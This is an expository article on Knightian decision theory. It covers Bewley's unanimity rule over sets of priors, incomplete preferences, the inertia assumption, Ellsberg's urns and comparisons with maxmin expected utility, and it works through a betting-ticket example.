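# Knightian decision theory: incomplete preferences and keeping the status quo

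## Risk, uncertainty and the assumption that every pair of options can be ranked

Knightian decision theory is a theory of choice under uncertainty that the Yale economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent assigns a single probability to each event and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Bewley's agent may hold a range of probabilities for the same event. It prefers one option to another only if that option has higher expected utility under every probability in the range. If the ranking depends on which probability is used, the agent keeps what it already has. The theory is named after Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished chances that people can measure from those they cannot.

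### Knight on risk and profit

Knight, an American economist, wanted to explain profit, which he defined as what remains after a firm has paid for labor, land and capital. In the textbook model of perfect competition, firms undercut one another until the price of a good equals the cost of these inputs, which leaves no profit. In actual markets, price equals cost only by accident, and firms end up with a surplus or a loss.

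Some economists had already attributed profit to risk. Knight replied that the word covered two different things. A shipper who knows from long records that one cargo in fifty sinks can enter the loss as a cost or pay an insurer to bear it. Every competitor can do the same, so the price rises just enough to cover the sinkings. Knight called a measurable chance like this "not in effect an uncertainty at all", because it does not stop anyone from planning. By contrast, a firm that launches a product nobody has sold before has no record to consult and no agreed figure to build into the price. It keeps a surplus if it has judged well and bears a loss if it has judged badly. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for unmeasurable cases like this, and held that they alone account for profit.

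John Maynard Keynes made a similar division in 1937, as Gilboa and Marinacci recount in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011). He separated roulette from matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. Many situations fall between these extremes. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a couple, John and Lisa, both 70-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood pressure, who look up their ten-year risk of heart disease on five online calculators. John's results range from 25% to 53%, and Lisa's from 11% to 27%. All five calculators draw on data, so the couple know something about their risk, but neither has a single probability to rely on.

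### States, lotteries and acts

To say exactly what John and Lisa lack, economists mostly use a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. It is an easier-to-use version of the theory of subjective probability that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954.

A ticket pays 100 if some event H occurs and nothing otherwise. A state is one complete way the world might turn out, as far as it matters to the choice. Here the states are H and not-H, and the outcomes are sums of money. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known chances, like those of a fair roulette wheel. A sure payment is a lottery with only one outcome. An act is an option, described by the lottery it gives in each state. The ticket is the act "100 in H, 0 in not-H", and buying it for 40 is the act "gain 60 in H, lose 40 in not-H". *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, on the HET Website, keeps the original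 racetrack vocabulary, comparing states to the results of a horse race, which have no official probabilities, and lotteries to roulette.

Acts f and g can be mixed: in each state, the mixture αf + (1−α)g gives a chance α of what f gives there and a chance 1−α of what g gives there. An equal mixture of the ticket on H and a ticket on not-H gives the holder a one-half chance of 100 whether or not H occurs. The outcome depends only on roulette and not on the horse race, even though each ticket alone depended entirely on H.

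A prior is a probability distribution over the states. Given a prior p and a utility function u, the expected utility of an act f is

EU_p(f) = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s)),

where u(f(s)) is the utility of the lottery that f gives in state s, that is, the average utility of its prizes weighted by their known chances. If p(H) = 0.45 and utility equals money, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.45 × 100 = 45.

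### The axioms behind a single prior

Nobody has to take this formula on trust, because one can derive it from conditions on preferences. Write f ≽ g when the agent weakly prefers f to g, meaning that it counts f as at least as good. It strictly prefers f, written f ≻ g, when f ≽ g holds and g ≽ f does not; it is indifferent when both hold. The conditions, in the form Gilboa and Marinacci give them, are these:

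- *Completeness*: for any two acts f and g, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f (or both).
- *Transitivity*: if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
- *Monotonicity*: if the agent finds the lottery from f at least as good as the lottery from g in every state, then f ≽ g.
- *Independence*: if f ≻ g, then αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h for every act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity* (the "Archimedean" axiom): if f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of f and h is worse than g.

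A coin toss illustrates independence. Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles. Both give h on tails, but on heads one gives f and the other gives g. Since the choice matters only on heads, an agent that prefers f to g should prefer the gamble containing f. Continuity rules out prizes so good, or disasters so bad, that the slightest chance of them outweighs everything else.

By a theorem, an agent who is not indifferent among all acts satisfies the axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a single prior p such that f ≽ g exactly when EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g). The prior is unique, and so is the utility function once its zero and unit are fixed.

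The axioms never mention a probability for H, but one can be derived from the preferences of a complete agent. Suppose the agent compares the ticket on H with a lottery that pays 100 with a known chance q. At q = 0 the lottery is no better than the ticket, and at q = 1 it is no worse. A complete agent can rank the two at every q, and continuity prevents its ranking from jumping straight from "the ticket is better" to "the lottery is better" as q rises. It must therefore be indifferent at some q, and that q is its probability for H. Without completeness, there can be a range of q over which the agent cannot rank the two, so no single number is its probability for H.

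### Ellsberg's urns

The standard reason for doubting that people have a single prior comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes choices in which many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor wish to. Gilboa and Marinacci present one of these choices using an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other sixty are yellow or green, in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow. The same people would rather bet on "yellow or green" than on "red or green", so both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

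No prior fits both choices. The preference for red over yellow requires P(red) > P(yellow). The preference for "yellow or green" requires P(yellow) + P(green) > P(red) + P(green), and subtracting P(green) from both sides gives P(yellow) > P(red). The choices also violate the independence axiom. A half-and-half mix of the bet on red and a bet on green amounts to a half chance of holding the bet on "red or green". The same mix of yellow and green amounts to a half chance of the bet on "yellow or green". By independence, anyone who prefers red to yellow should therefore prefer "red or green" to "yellow or green", but people choose the reverse. Ellsberg's other experiment has two urns of black and white balls, one with fifty of each and one of unknown composition. People tend to prefer the known urn whether the winning color is black or white. When an agent cannot attach a single probability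 to an uncertain event, economists call the uncertainty ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty.

Defenders of the single prior have a good answer about the urns. The information about black and white in the unknown urn is perfectly symmetric, so one half is the natural probability for each. Better still, a bettor can toss a fair coin to choose a color, and then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. This is again the mixture of a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H. Gilboa and Marinacci accept this argument for urns but deny that it applies much more widely. Suppose an investor in a beach resort wants the probability that the globe will warm by at least 4 degrees within ten years. The two possibilities, that it will and that it will not, are not symmetric, and if she gives each a probability of one half, she has no reason not to do the same for 5 degrees.

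A Bayesian, someone who holds that every uncertainty should have a probability, can still tell the investor to choose some number and stick to it for the sake of consistency, even if the number is arbitrary. Savage's axioms imply that she should have a probability but don't tell her which, and Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that it is rational to base important decisions on a number she knows to be arbitrary.

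Anyone who sides with Gilboa and Marinacci has to give up an axiom, and Hill (2018) sets out the options in *Decision under Uncertainty*. The two main alternatives both replace the single prior with a set of priors. Maxmin expected utility ranks every act by its lowest expected utility over the set, which keeps completeness but weakens the requirement that Ellsberg's subjects violate. Bewley's rule keeps that requirement and drops completeness. In Hill's example, the probability of drawing black from the unknown urn ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. On that set, Bewley's rule does not rank a bet on the known urn against a bet on the unknown one, whereas most of Ellsberg's subjects clearly preferred the known urn. Their choices therefore do not directly support Bewley's rule, and the case against completeness needs a separate argument.

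### Aumann's doubt

That argument is older than Bewley's paper. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, and Anscombe recognized that it is unrealistic to expect a person always to be able to compare two alternatives. Aumann went further in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that other axioms also described real people inaccurately, but that only completeness was hard to accept even as an ideal. Someone who notices that her preferences run in a circle will usually feel she has made a mistake, but she need not feel that way if she cannot rank two complicated or far-fetched gambles. In Aumann's example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance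 of tea, prefers the lottery when the chances are swapped, and declines to name the exact break-even point in between. Aumann asked whether it would be rational to force him to name one.

Aumann also showed that much of utility theory holds without the completeness axiom. An agent that satisfies the other axioms still has a utility function that gives x a higher utility than y whenever the agent prefers x to y, though x can have the higher utility without the agent preferring it. (In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann reported that one theorem was false as stated and held only under stronger assumptions.) According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), Dubra and colleagues refined this result in 2004, showing that such an agent prefers one lottery to another when every utility function in a set ranks it higher.

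In Aumann's example, the chances of getting cocoa, coffee or tea are known, so the drinker is undecided about tastes. John and Lisa, who are deciding whether to buy extra health insurance, may know what they want but be unsure about the facts. Bewley's theory models this second kind of indecision, using one utility function and many priors.

Completeness can be defended on the grounds that people have to choose in the end, and must have preferred whatever they choose. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, points out that this defence depends on an ambiguity in the word "preference". Completeness is natural enough if "preference" means what a person would pick, but if it means a psychological state, people obviously sometimes have no preference either way. Critics who say that an agent may lack a preference must still explain what the agent then does.

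### Bewley's proposal and a running example

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) removed completeness from the Anscombe-Aumann axioms and added the inertia assumption, that an agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. He offered the result as one way of making Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty rigorous. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) explains that an agent perceives only risk if its set of priors contains a single prior, and ambiguity if the set contains more than one. Knight might have objected that a set of priors has exact boundaries, so the uncertainty it represents is already partly measured.

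The paper circulated from November 1986 as a discussion paper of Yale's Cowles Foundation and appeared in the journal *Decisions in Economics and Finance* in 2002. Bewley wrote three sequels: *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (1987), *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* (1988), and *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship: A Knightian View* (1989). A journal version of the 1988 paper, *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, followed in 2011.

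The running example from here on is the ticket on H, which pays 100 if H occurs and nothing otherwise. Utility is linear in money, so each extra unit adds the same amount of utility however much the agent already has. This rules out ordinary risk aversion, so any reluctance to trade has to come from the probabilities. The agent's set of priors contains every probability for H from 0.3 to 0.6. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, treats the width of such a range as a measure of how much Knightian uncertainty the decision-maker faces. In this example, the width is 0.3.

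Under a prior p, the ticket's expected value is 100p, which ranges from 30 to 60. The status quo is to own no ticket and keep one's money. An agent with the single prior 0.45 would buy at any price below 45 and refuse at any price above it. For the agent with the whole range of priors, the expected gain from buying at a price x is 100p − x, and the decision depends on whether this gain has the same sign under every prior. At a price of 25, the expected gain is between 5 and 35, so buying is better under every prior. At 70, buying has an expected loss of at least 10 under every prior. At 40, buying has an expected loss of 10 under the prior 0.3 but an expected gain of 20 under the prior 0.6.

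## Preferring an act only when every prior agrees

Let C be the agent's set of priors. Bewley's unanimity rule ranks two acts f and g like this:

f ≻ g if and only if EU_p(f) > EU_p(g) for every prior p in C.

In the running example, the ticket on H has an expected value between 30 and 60, depending on the prior. The agent therefore prefers the ticket to any sure payment below 30, and prefers any sure payment above 60 to the ticket. The ticket and a sure payment between 30 and 60 are incomparable.

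The rule compares two acts under one prior at a time, so the agent can prefer one of them even when their ranges of expected value overlap. Suppose a second ticket pays 101 if H occurs and 1 if it does not. Its expected value runs from 31 to 61, while the first ticket's runs from 30 to 60. The agent prefers the second ticket because it is worth exactly 1 more under every prior. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a more cautious rule that does compare ranges. On their rule, one act beats another only if its lowest expected utility is above the other's highest. An agent following it would not prefer the second ticket, even though that ticket pays more whatever happens. Echenique and colleagues want to explain experiments on voting, auctions and matching in which people fail to choose an option that is better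 in every state, which Bewley's agent would always prefer.

### The axioms without completeness

An agent with many priors could use them in other ways. It could prefer whichever act does better under most of them, for instance, but majority preferences can run in a circle. The unanimity rule has a stronger claim, because it follows from the axioms for a single prior once completeness applies only to acts whose outcome does not depend on the state. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, prove this for a weak preference relation ≽ that meets six conditions:

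- *Preorder*: ≽ is transitive, and f ≽ f for every act f.
- *Monotonicity*: unchanged from the axioms for a single prior.
- *Independence*: f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h, for every act h and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if a mixture of f and g is at least as good as h for weights arbitrarily close to λ, it is also at least as good at λ itself, and the same goes for "at least as bad".
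- *Nontriviality*: the agent strictly prefers some act to some other act.
- *Completeness for constant acts*: if f gives the same lottery in every state, and so does g, then f ≽ g or g ≽ f.

Constant acts include every sum of cash and every lottery with known chances. The agent must therefore be able to rank 40 in cash against a coin toss for 100, but not necessarily against the ticket.

Independence must now hold in both directions, so that the agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if it weakly prefers a mixture of f with h to the same mixture of g with h. When preferences are complete, it is enough to require that a preference for f over g survives mixing with h, because the converse follows. If the agent did not weakly prefer f to g, it would strictly prefer g to f, and so would strictly prefer the mixture containing g. An agent with incomplete preferences could rank the mixtures without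 ranking f and g. The two-way axiom rules this out, so an agent that can rank two gambles that differ only on heads can also rank what they give on heads.

Gilboa and colleagues read f ≽ g as a preference that the agent could justify to other people. On this reading, the axioms work like rules of inference. Someone who has shown that f is at least as good as g, and that g is at least as good as h, has also shown that f is at least as good as h. The usual argument for independence likewise extends a justification from one comparison to another. Completeness is different, because the evidence may not justify a ranking in either direction. Gilboa and colleagues concede that which axioms people find convincing is partly an empirical question.

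The theorem is that ≽ satisfies the six conditions if and only if there are a utility function u, not constant, and a nonempty, closed and convex set of priors C such that

f ≽ g exactly when EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for every prior p in C.

A convex set contains every weighted average of any two priors in it, and a closed set contains its boundary, as the range from 0.3 to 0.6 does if it includes both endpoints. The set C is unique, and so is u once its zero and unit are fixed. Bewley had proved a theorem of this kind for strict preference in 1986. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, credit Girón and Ríos with a similar result from 1980.

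### From preferences to priors

One direction of the theorem is easy to check. Expected utility under any single prior satisfies transitivity, monotonicity, independence and continuity, so a preference that requires every prior to agree satisfies them too. Completeness also holds under each single prior, but it can fail when all must agree, because f can have higher expected utility under one prior and g under another. It still holds for constant acts, whose expected utility is the same under every prior.

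The proof of the other direction constructs a set of priors from the preferences alone. It takes six steps when there are finitely many states.

1. *Find the utility function.* On constant acts the agent's preferences are complete and satisfy the other axioms of expected utility, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function u. Each act f then becomes a list of numbers, U(f), with one utility for each state. If two acts have the same list, the agent is indifferent between them by monotonicity.

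2. *Reduce each comparison to a difference.* Suppose that f ≽ g, and that another pair of acts has the same difference in utilities: U(f′) − U(g′) = U(f) − U(g). By independence, ½f + ½g′ ≽ ½g + ½g′. The left-hand mixture has the same utilities as ½f′ + ½g, because U(f) + U(g′) = U(f′) + U(g). So ½f′ + ½g ≽ ½g′ + ½g, and removing the common part g leaves f′ ≽ g′. Whether the agent weakly prefers one act to another therefore depends only on the difference between their lists.

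3. *Collect the differences.* Let K be the set of all differences U(f) − U(g) for which f ≽ g, together with all their positive multiples. If d and e are in K, so is d + e: after scaling both down, one can find acts with f ≽ g ≽ h whose successive differences are d and e, and transitivity gives f ≽ h. A set that is closed under addition and positive multiplication in this way is a convex cone. Continuity ensures that K includes its boundary, and monotonicity that it includes every list with no negative entry.

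4. *Separate.* Now take acts f and g for which f ≽ g fails. Their difference d = U(f) − U(g) lies outside K. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface through the origin has all of K on one side and d strictly on the other. In other words, there are weights v(s), one for each state, such that Σ_s v(s)k(s) ≥ 0 for every k in K, while Σ_s v(s)d(s) < 0.

5. *Turn the weights into a prior.* No weight is negative, because K contains the list with 1 in any one state and 0 in the others. The weights are not all zero either, since then Σ_s v(s)d(s) would be zero. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a prior p, and Σ_s p(s)d(s) is just EU_p(f) − EU_p(g). So f has a lower expected utility than g under p.

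6. *Assemble the set.* Let C contain every prior p for which Σ_s p(s)k(s) ≥ 0 for all k in K. If f ≽ g, then the difference is in K and f does at least as well as g under every prior in C. If f ≽ g fails, step 5 supplies a prior in C under which f does worse. Nontriviality guarantees that f ≽ g fails for some pair, so C is not empty.

With two states, one can draw K as a region in the plane, with the difference in H on one axis and the difference in not-H on the other. In the running example, K is a wedge. The ticket minus a sure 30 is the point (70, −30), which lies on one edge because its expected value is zero under the prior 0.3. A sure 60 minus the ticket is (−40, 60), which lies on the other edge because its expected value is zero under the prior 0.6. The ticket minus a sure 40 is (60, −40). Both this point and its opposite, (−60, 40), lie outside the wedge, so the agent cannot rank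 the ticket against 40. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 separate (60, −40) from the wedge, since 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10, which is an expected loss of 10 from buying the ticket at 40 under the lowest prior.

Step 3 needs more care when there are infinitely many states, because a cone can contain the limits along every straight line and still not be closed. Gilboa and colleagues show that monotonicity rules this out. More generally, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that continuity along mixtures is enough for a representation by a set of functions when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

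### How much the preferences reveal

The agent's preferences between the ticket and cash are enough to determine its set of priors. The agent prefers the ticket to any amount below 30 and prefers any amount above 60 to the ticket, so the endpoints are 0.3 and 0.6. The general proof of uniqueness works the same way. If two closed convex sets of priors differ, one contains a prior that the other lacks. A hyperplane separating that prior from the other set yields an act and a sure payment that one agent ranks and the other does not.

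Requiring the set of priors to be convex is partly a convention, however. An agent whose only priors are 0.3 and 0.6 has the same preferences as one whose priors cover the whole range, because expected utility under any prior in between is a weighted average of the expected utilities under those two. An observer therefore can't tell from the preferences whether the agent takes every probability in the range seriously or is just undecided between two forecasters.

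Removing priors from C can add preferences but never removes any. If only one prior is left, the wedge K becomes a half-plane. Every difference or its opposite lies in that half-plane, so the agent can rank any two acts. Conversely, an agent who can rank any two acts has only one prior, and the theory reduces to standard expected utility, as *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* notes. If C contained two priors that disagreed about the probability of some event, the agent could not rank a ticket on that event against a lottery whose known chance of winning lay between the two probabilities. If C contains every possible prior, K shrinks to the lists with no negative entry, and the agent weakly prefers f to g only if f is at least as good in every state.

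This approach relies heavily on lotteries with known chances. Alon and Lehrer do without them and start from judgments that one event is at least as likely as another. Under suitable axioms, a set of priors can also represent these judgments, but the set need not be unique. The agent in the running example cannot say whether H or not-H is more likely. Neither can an agent whose probabilities for H run from 0.4 to 0.7, or one whose probabilities run from 0 to 1. With only two states to compare, all three agents make identical judgments.

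The theorem does not specify which priors an agent should admit. Gilboa and colleagues compare deciding what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics, which is also partly a matter of judgment. If John distrusts the calculator that gave him the highest heart risk and drops it, his set of priors shrinks and he can rank more insurance policies, but the axioms do not determine whether he should drop it.

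### Strict and weak preference

The rule at the start of this section is Bewley's version, which requires a strictly higher expected utility under every prior. The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues concerns the weak version, which requires an expected utility at least as high under every prior. The weak version also gives a strict preference if we say that the agent strictly prefers f to g when f ≽ g holds and g ≽ f does not. This strict preference differs slightly from Bewley's because it requires f only to do at least as well under every prior and better under at least one.

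The two definitions differ when an act breaks even under some priors and gains under the rest. At a price of exactly 30, the ticket breaks even under the prior 0.3 and gains under every other prior, so the agent strictly prefers to buy on the derived definition but not on Bewley's. A disagreement at a single price matters little, but the case is more awkward when the set includes a prior that gives some state zero probability. Suppose the range for H ran from 0 to 0.6 and someone offered the ticket as a gift. The ticket can only help, but its expected gain is zero under the prior 0, so Bewley's agent has no strict preference for accepting it. Requiring every prior in the set to give every state a positive probability avoids this problem.

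There is also a technical reason to keep Bewley's version. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, cite a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971. Economists usually assume that small changes do not overturn a strict preference and that weak preferences survive in the limit. Schmeidler showed that, on a connected space of options, a transitive weak preference and the strict preference derived from it can have both properties only if the agent's preferences are complete. In the running example, an agent following the derived definition strictly prefers the ticket to a sure 30 but not to 30.01, so a tiny change overturns the preference. Bewley's agent strictly prefers the ticket to every sure amount below 30, and a small enough increase in any such amount does not overturn that preference.

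Karni and Vierø therefore take strict preference as basic, arguing that it also has a clearer meaning for choice. Following Galaabaatar and Karni, they say that the agent weakly prefers f to g if, whenever it strictly prefers an act h to f, it also strictly prefers h to g. Under Bewley's rule, this definition recovers the weak unanimity rule (leaving aside acts so good that nothing is better). If g did better than f under some prior, then f with a small enough bonus in every state would be strictly better than f but not strictly better than g, so the agent would not weakly prefer f to g.

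From here on, ≻ is Bewley's strict preference and ≽ is the weak unanimity rule. Two acts are incomparable when neither is weakly preferred to the other. The ticket and a sure 30 are comparable, since the agent weakly prefers the ticket. But the agent does not strictly prefer the ticket, so under Bewley's theory it has no reason to pay 30 for it.

### Indecision about tastes

The theory so far does not cover Aumann's drinker, who could not name the chance of tea that made a lottery over tea and coffee exactly as good as cocoa. All the drinker's options are constant acts, and the theory requires the agent to rank all constant acts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had remarked that a theory of such people would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) developed such a theory in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness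 Axiom*. They drop completeness for lotteries with known chances and keep transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent who satisfies these axioms weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function in a fixed set.

For the drinker, tea could have utility 1, coffee utility 0, and cocoa any utility from 0.4 to 0.6. A lottery between tea and coffee then beats cocoa if the chance of tea is 75%, loses to it if the chance is 25%, and is incomparable with it if the chance is 50%. The mathematics is the same as for the ticket, with utilities in place of probabilities. The proof by Dubra and colleagues also forms a convex cone from the differences between ranked lotteries and uses a hyperplane to separate it from any difference outside. Here the hyperplane yields a utility function, because the differences are between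 probabilities and the weights on them are utilities.

Their uniqueness result is looser because probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the scale of a prior, whereas multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no preference. Two sets of utility functions therefore represent the same preferences when they generate the same closed convex cone, once one adds the constant functions to each. Dubra and colleagues also show that a suitably weighted sum of the functions in the set is a single utility function of the kind Aumann described. But one cannot tell from it which lotteries the agent finds incomparable, because it ranks those too.

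An agent may be undecided about both its prior and its utility function. In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) axiomatize the preferences of an agent that has a set of pairs, each a prior and a utility function, and prefers f to g when f has higher expected utility under every pair. A working-paper version, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, presents Bewley's model and the model with one prior and many utility functions as special cases.

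Completeness for constant acts is the axiom that separates Bewley's model from the general one. A constant act gives the same outcome in every state, so an agent that cannot rank two of them must be undecided about tastes. If it can rank them all, one utility function is enough and any remaining indecision comes from beliefs. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) axiomatizes the opposite case, in which the agent has one prior and many utility functions. It also shows that, given independence and continuity, a condition of partial completeness holds exactly when preferences fit one of these two cases.

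Karni and Vierø measure indecision about beliefs separately from indecision about tastes. For beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same two prizes and a known chance of winning. Tastes don't affect this comparison because the prizes are the same on both sides and the agent knows which one it prefers. For tastes, they compare a lottery with known chances against cash. Comparing the bet with cash reflects both kinds of indecision.

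Suppose the agent in the running example is also unsure how much it dislikes risk, and considers two utility functions, money itself and its square root. Under the square root, a chance p of winning 100 is worth 100p² in cash, so a coin toss for 100 is worth 25 rather than 50. The table gives the break-even point in each comparison, or the range over which the agent has no strict preference.

| Priors for H | Utility functions | Ticket against a known chance of 100 | Coin toss for 100 against cash | Ticket against cash |
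|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 only | money | 0.45 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | money | 0.3 to 0.6 | 50 | 30 to 60 |
| 0.45 only | money, square root | 0.45 | 25 to 50 | 20.25 to 45 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | money, square root | 0.3 to 0.6 | 25 to 50 | 9 to 60 |

In the last row, the ticket's cash range is 51 wide. Beliefs alone produce a range of 30 and tastes alone a range of 24.75. These sum to 54.75, so the two kinds of indecision do not simply add.

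Bewley's theory assumes that preferences over constant acts are complete, which substantially restricts the people it can describe. Karni and Vierø describe a patient who must choose between a treatment that should add 20 years of life at 70% quality and another that should add 15 years at 90% quality. The patient may accept both forecasts and still have no preference, and more information about the chances would not help. So experimenters who find that people cannot rank two bets still have to work out whether beliefs or tastes are responsible.

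## Incomparability, indifference and ambiguity aversion

An agent that owns the ticket on H and turns down 40 for it may be unable to rank the two, or may consider them exactly equal and see no point in trading. An agent that has 40 and declines to buy the ticket may dislike ambiguity. A single refusal does not distinguish these explanations, but a few more offers do.

### The small-bonus test

An agent whose only prior is 0.45 is indifferent between the ticket and a sure 45. Adding 1 to either option makes the agent prefer it.

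For the agent with priors from 0.3 to 0.6, the ticket and 45 are incomparable, and they remain so when 1 is added to the ticket. The ticket plus 1 is worth between 31 and 61, depending on the prior, so it is worth more than 45 under some priors and less under others. The agent has a strict preference only if the bonus added to either option exceeds 15.

Transitivity explains the difference. If the agent were indifferent between the ticket and 45, and preferred the ticket plus 1 to the ticket alone, it would have to prefer the ticket plus 1 to 45. Incomparability is not transitive. The agent cannot rank the ticket against 45 or 46, yet it prefers 46 to 45.

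Bewley's agent can also be indifferent between two acts, but only if they have the same expected utility under every prior. In Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls out of 90, every prior gives red a probability of one third, so the agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a lottery with a known one-third chance of the same prize. Faro (2014) points out in *Variational Bewley Preferences* that, with only two states and more than one prior, indifference requires the two acts to give equally good outcomes in each state.

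The test has to add the bonus to each option in turn. The agent weakly prefers the ticket to a sure 30, and adding 1 to the ticket makes the preference strict, as it would if the agent had been indifferent. But adding 1 to the cash makes the two options incomparable, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the cash.

### Maxmin expected utility

An agent that dislikes ambiguity can still rank everything. Maxmin expected utility, which Abraham Wald introduced in statistics and Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, gives each act the value

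V(f) = min over p in C of EU_p(f),

and ranks acts by this number. The ticket is worth 30 and a sure 40 is worth 40, so the agent prefers the cash. It is indifferent between the ticket and a sure 30, and a bonus of 1 on either side breaks the tie.

Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only for mixtures with constant acts. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, an equal mixture of the two is at least as good as either. To defend this departure from independence, Gilboa and colleagues describe an agent that knows nothing about two states and has to choose between a bet on one and a bet on the other. With no reason to favor either bet, the agent may treat them as equal. But an equal mixture removes the uncertainty, so the agent can prefer it to either bet without feeling that it has contradicted itself. In the running example, a ticket paying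 100 if H does not occur has an expected value between 40 and 70, so its maxmin value is 40. The equal mixture of the two tickets is worth 50 under every prior, more than the maxmin value of either ticket.

Maxmin compares the worst case of f with the worst case of g, and the two worst cases may come from different priors. Bewley's rule uses the same prior on both sides and requires that

min over p in C of [EU_p(f) − EU_p(g)] > 0.

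If g is a sure amount, its value is the same under every prior, so the two conditions for preferring f are equivalent. Under either rule, an agent holding cash will therefore buy the ticket at any price below 30 but not above 30.

The rules predict different choices when the agent already holds the ticket. The maxmin agent sells for 40 because it values the ticket at only 30, but Bewley's agent keeps the ticket unless the offer exceeds 60. Bewley's agent seems to dislike ambiguity when it holds cash and to like ambiguity when it holds the ticket. Echenique and colleagues find the same combination in their own more cautious rule, and were apparently the first to point out that attitudes to ambiguity could differ between the status quo and its alternatives. Experiments can therefore distinguish Bewley's rule from maxmin if people start with an ambiguous endowment they may keep or exchange,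 but not if everyone starts with cash.

### Unanimity as justification, maxmin as forced choice

Gilboa and colleagues treat the two rules as parts of one process. Their agent has two preference relations. One contains the "objectively rational" preferences, which follow the unanimity rule and which the agent can justify to others. The other contains the preferences it acts on when it has to choose. These are complete and "subjectively rational", meaning that nobody can convince the agent that they are wrong. Two axioms connect the relations:

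- *Consistency*: if the agent can justify weakly preferring f to g, it also weakly prefers f to g when forced to choose.
- *Caution*: if the agent cannot justify weakly preferring an act g to a constant act x, it weakly prefers x to g when forced to choose.

Suppose the justified preferences satisfy the axioms for unanimity, and the forced ones satisfy monotonicity, continuity and independence for mixtures with constant acts. Then the two linking axioms hold exactly when the same utility function and set of priors represent both relations, the justified one by unanimity and the forced one by maxmin. Uncertainty aversion need not be a separate axiom, because caution implies it.

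The ticket shows why. Its expected value is at least 30 under every prior, so the agent can justify weakly preferring it to any sure amount up to 30. By consistency, the agent also weakly prefers the ticket to these amounts when forced to choose. For any larger amount, the ticket's expected value under the prior 0.3 is less than the cash, so by caution the agent weakly prefers the cash. When forced to choose, the agent therefore values the ticket at 30, its lowest expected value. The same argument applies to every act.

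Most doubts about this result concern the caution assumption. Gilboa and colleagues call it much more demanding than consistency, and accept that it is as extreme as the maxmin rule. Without caution, an agent forced to choose could apply maxmin to a smaller set of priors, or pick one prior from the set and maximize expected utility. If it picked a prior of 0.45, it would sell the ticket for anything above 45. So the unanimity rule alone does not lead to ambiguity aversion. Bewley's inertia assumption also settles the cases that unanimity leaves open, but it favors the status quo rather than certainty.

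*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) applies the combination to epidemiologists advising a government on COVID-19 in March 2020. If the epidemiologists all favor a lockdown over herd immunity, the government follows their advice. If they disagree, it adopts the policy with the better worst-case expected utility, which is one version of the precautionary principle.

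### When either choice is acceptable

An agent could also regard a choice as acceptable if at least one prior supports it. Lehrer and Teper axiomatized this rule in 2011 under the name justifiable preferences:

f ≽ g if and only if EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for some prior p in C.

The rule is complete, because any single prior ranks f and g, but it is not transitive. The agent may choose 40 over the ticket (if p is 0.3) and may choose the ticket over 41 (if p is 0.6), but it never chooses 40 over 41.

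In *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2016) pair the justifiable rule with unanimity, as Gilboa and colleagues did with maxmin. Unanimity represents the agent's judgments about what is better for it, and the justifiable relation represents what it might choose. Under one of their axioms, an agent that does not judge f to be at least as good as g may choose g. On their account, completing the preferences with maxmin means giving up independence, and completing them with the justifiable rule means giving up transitivity.

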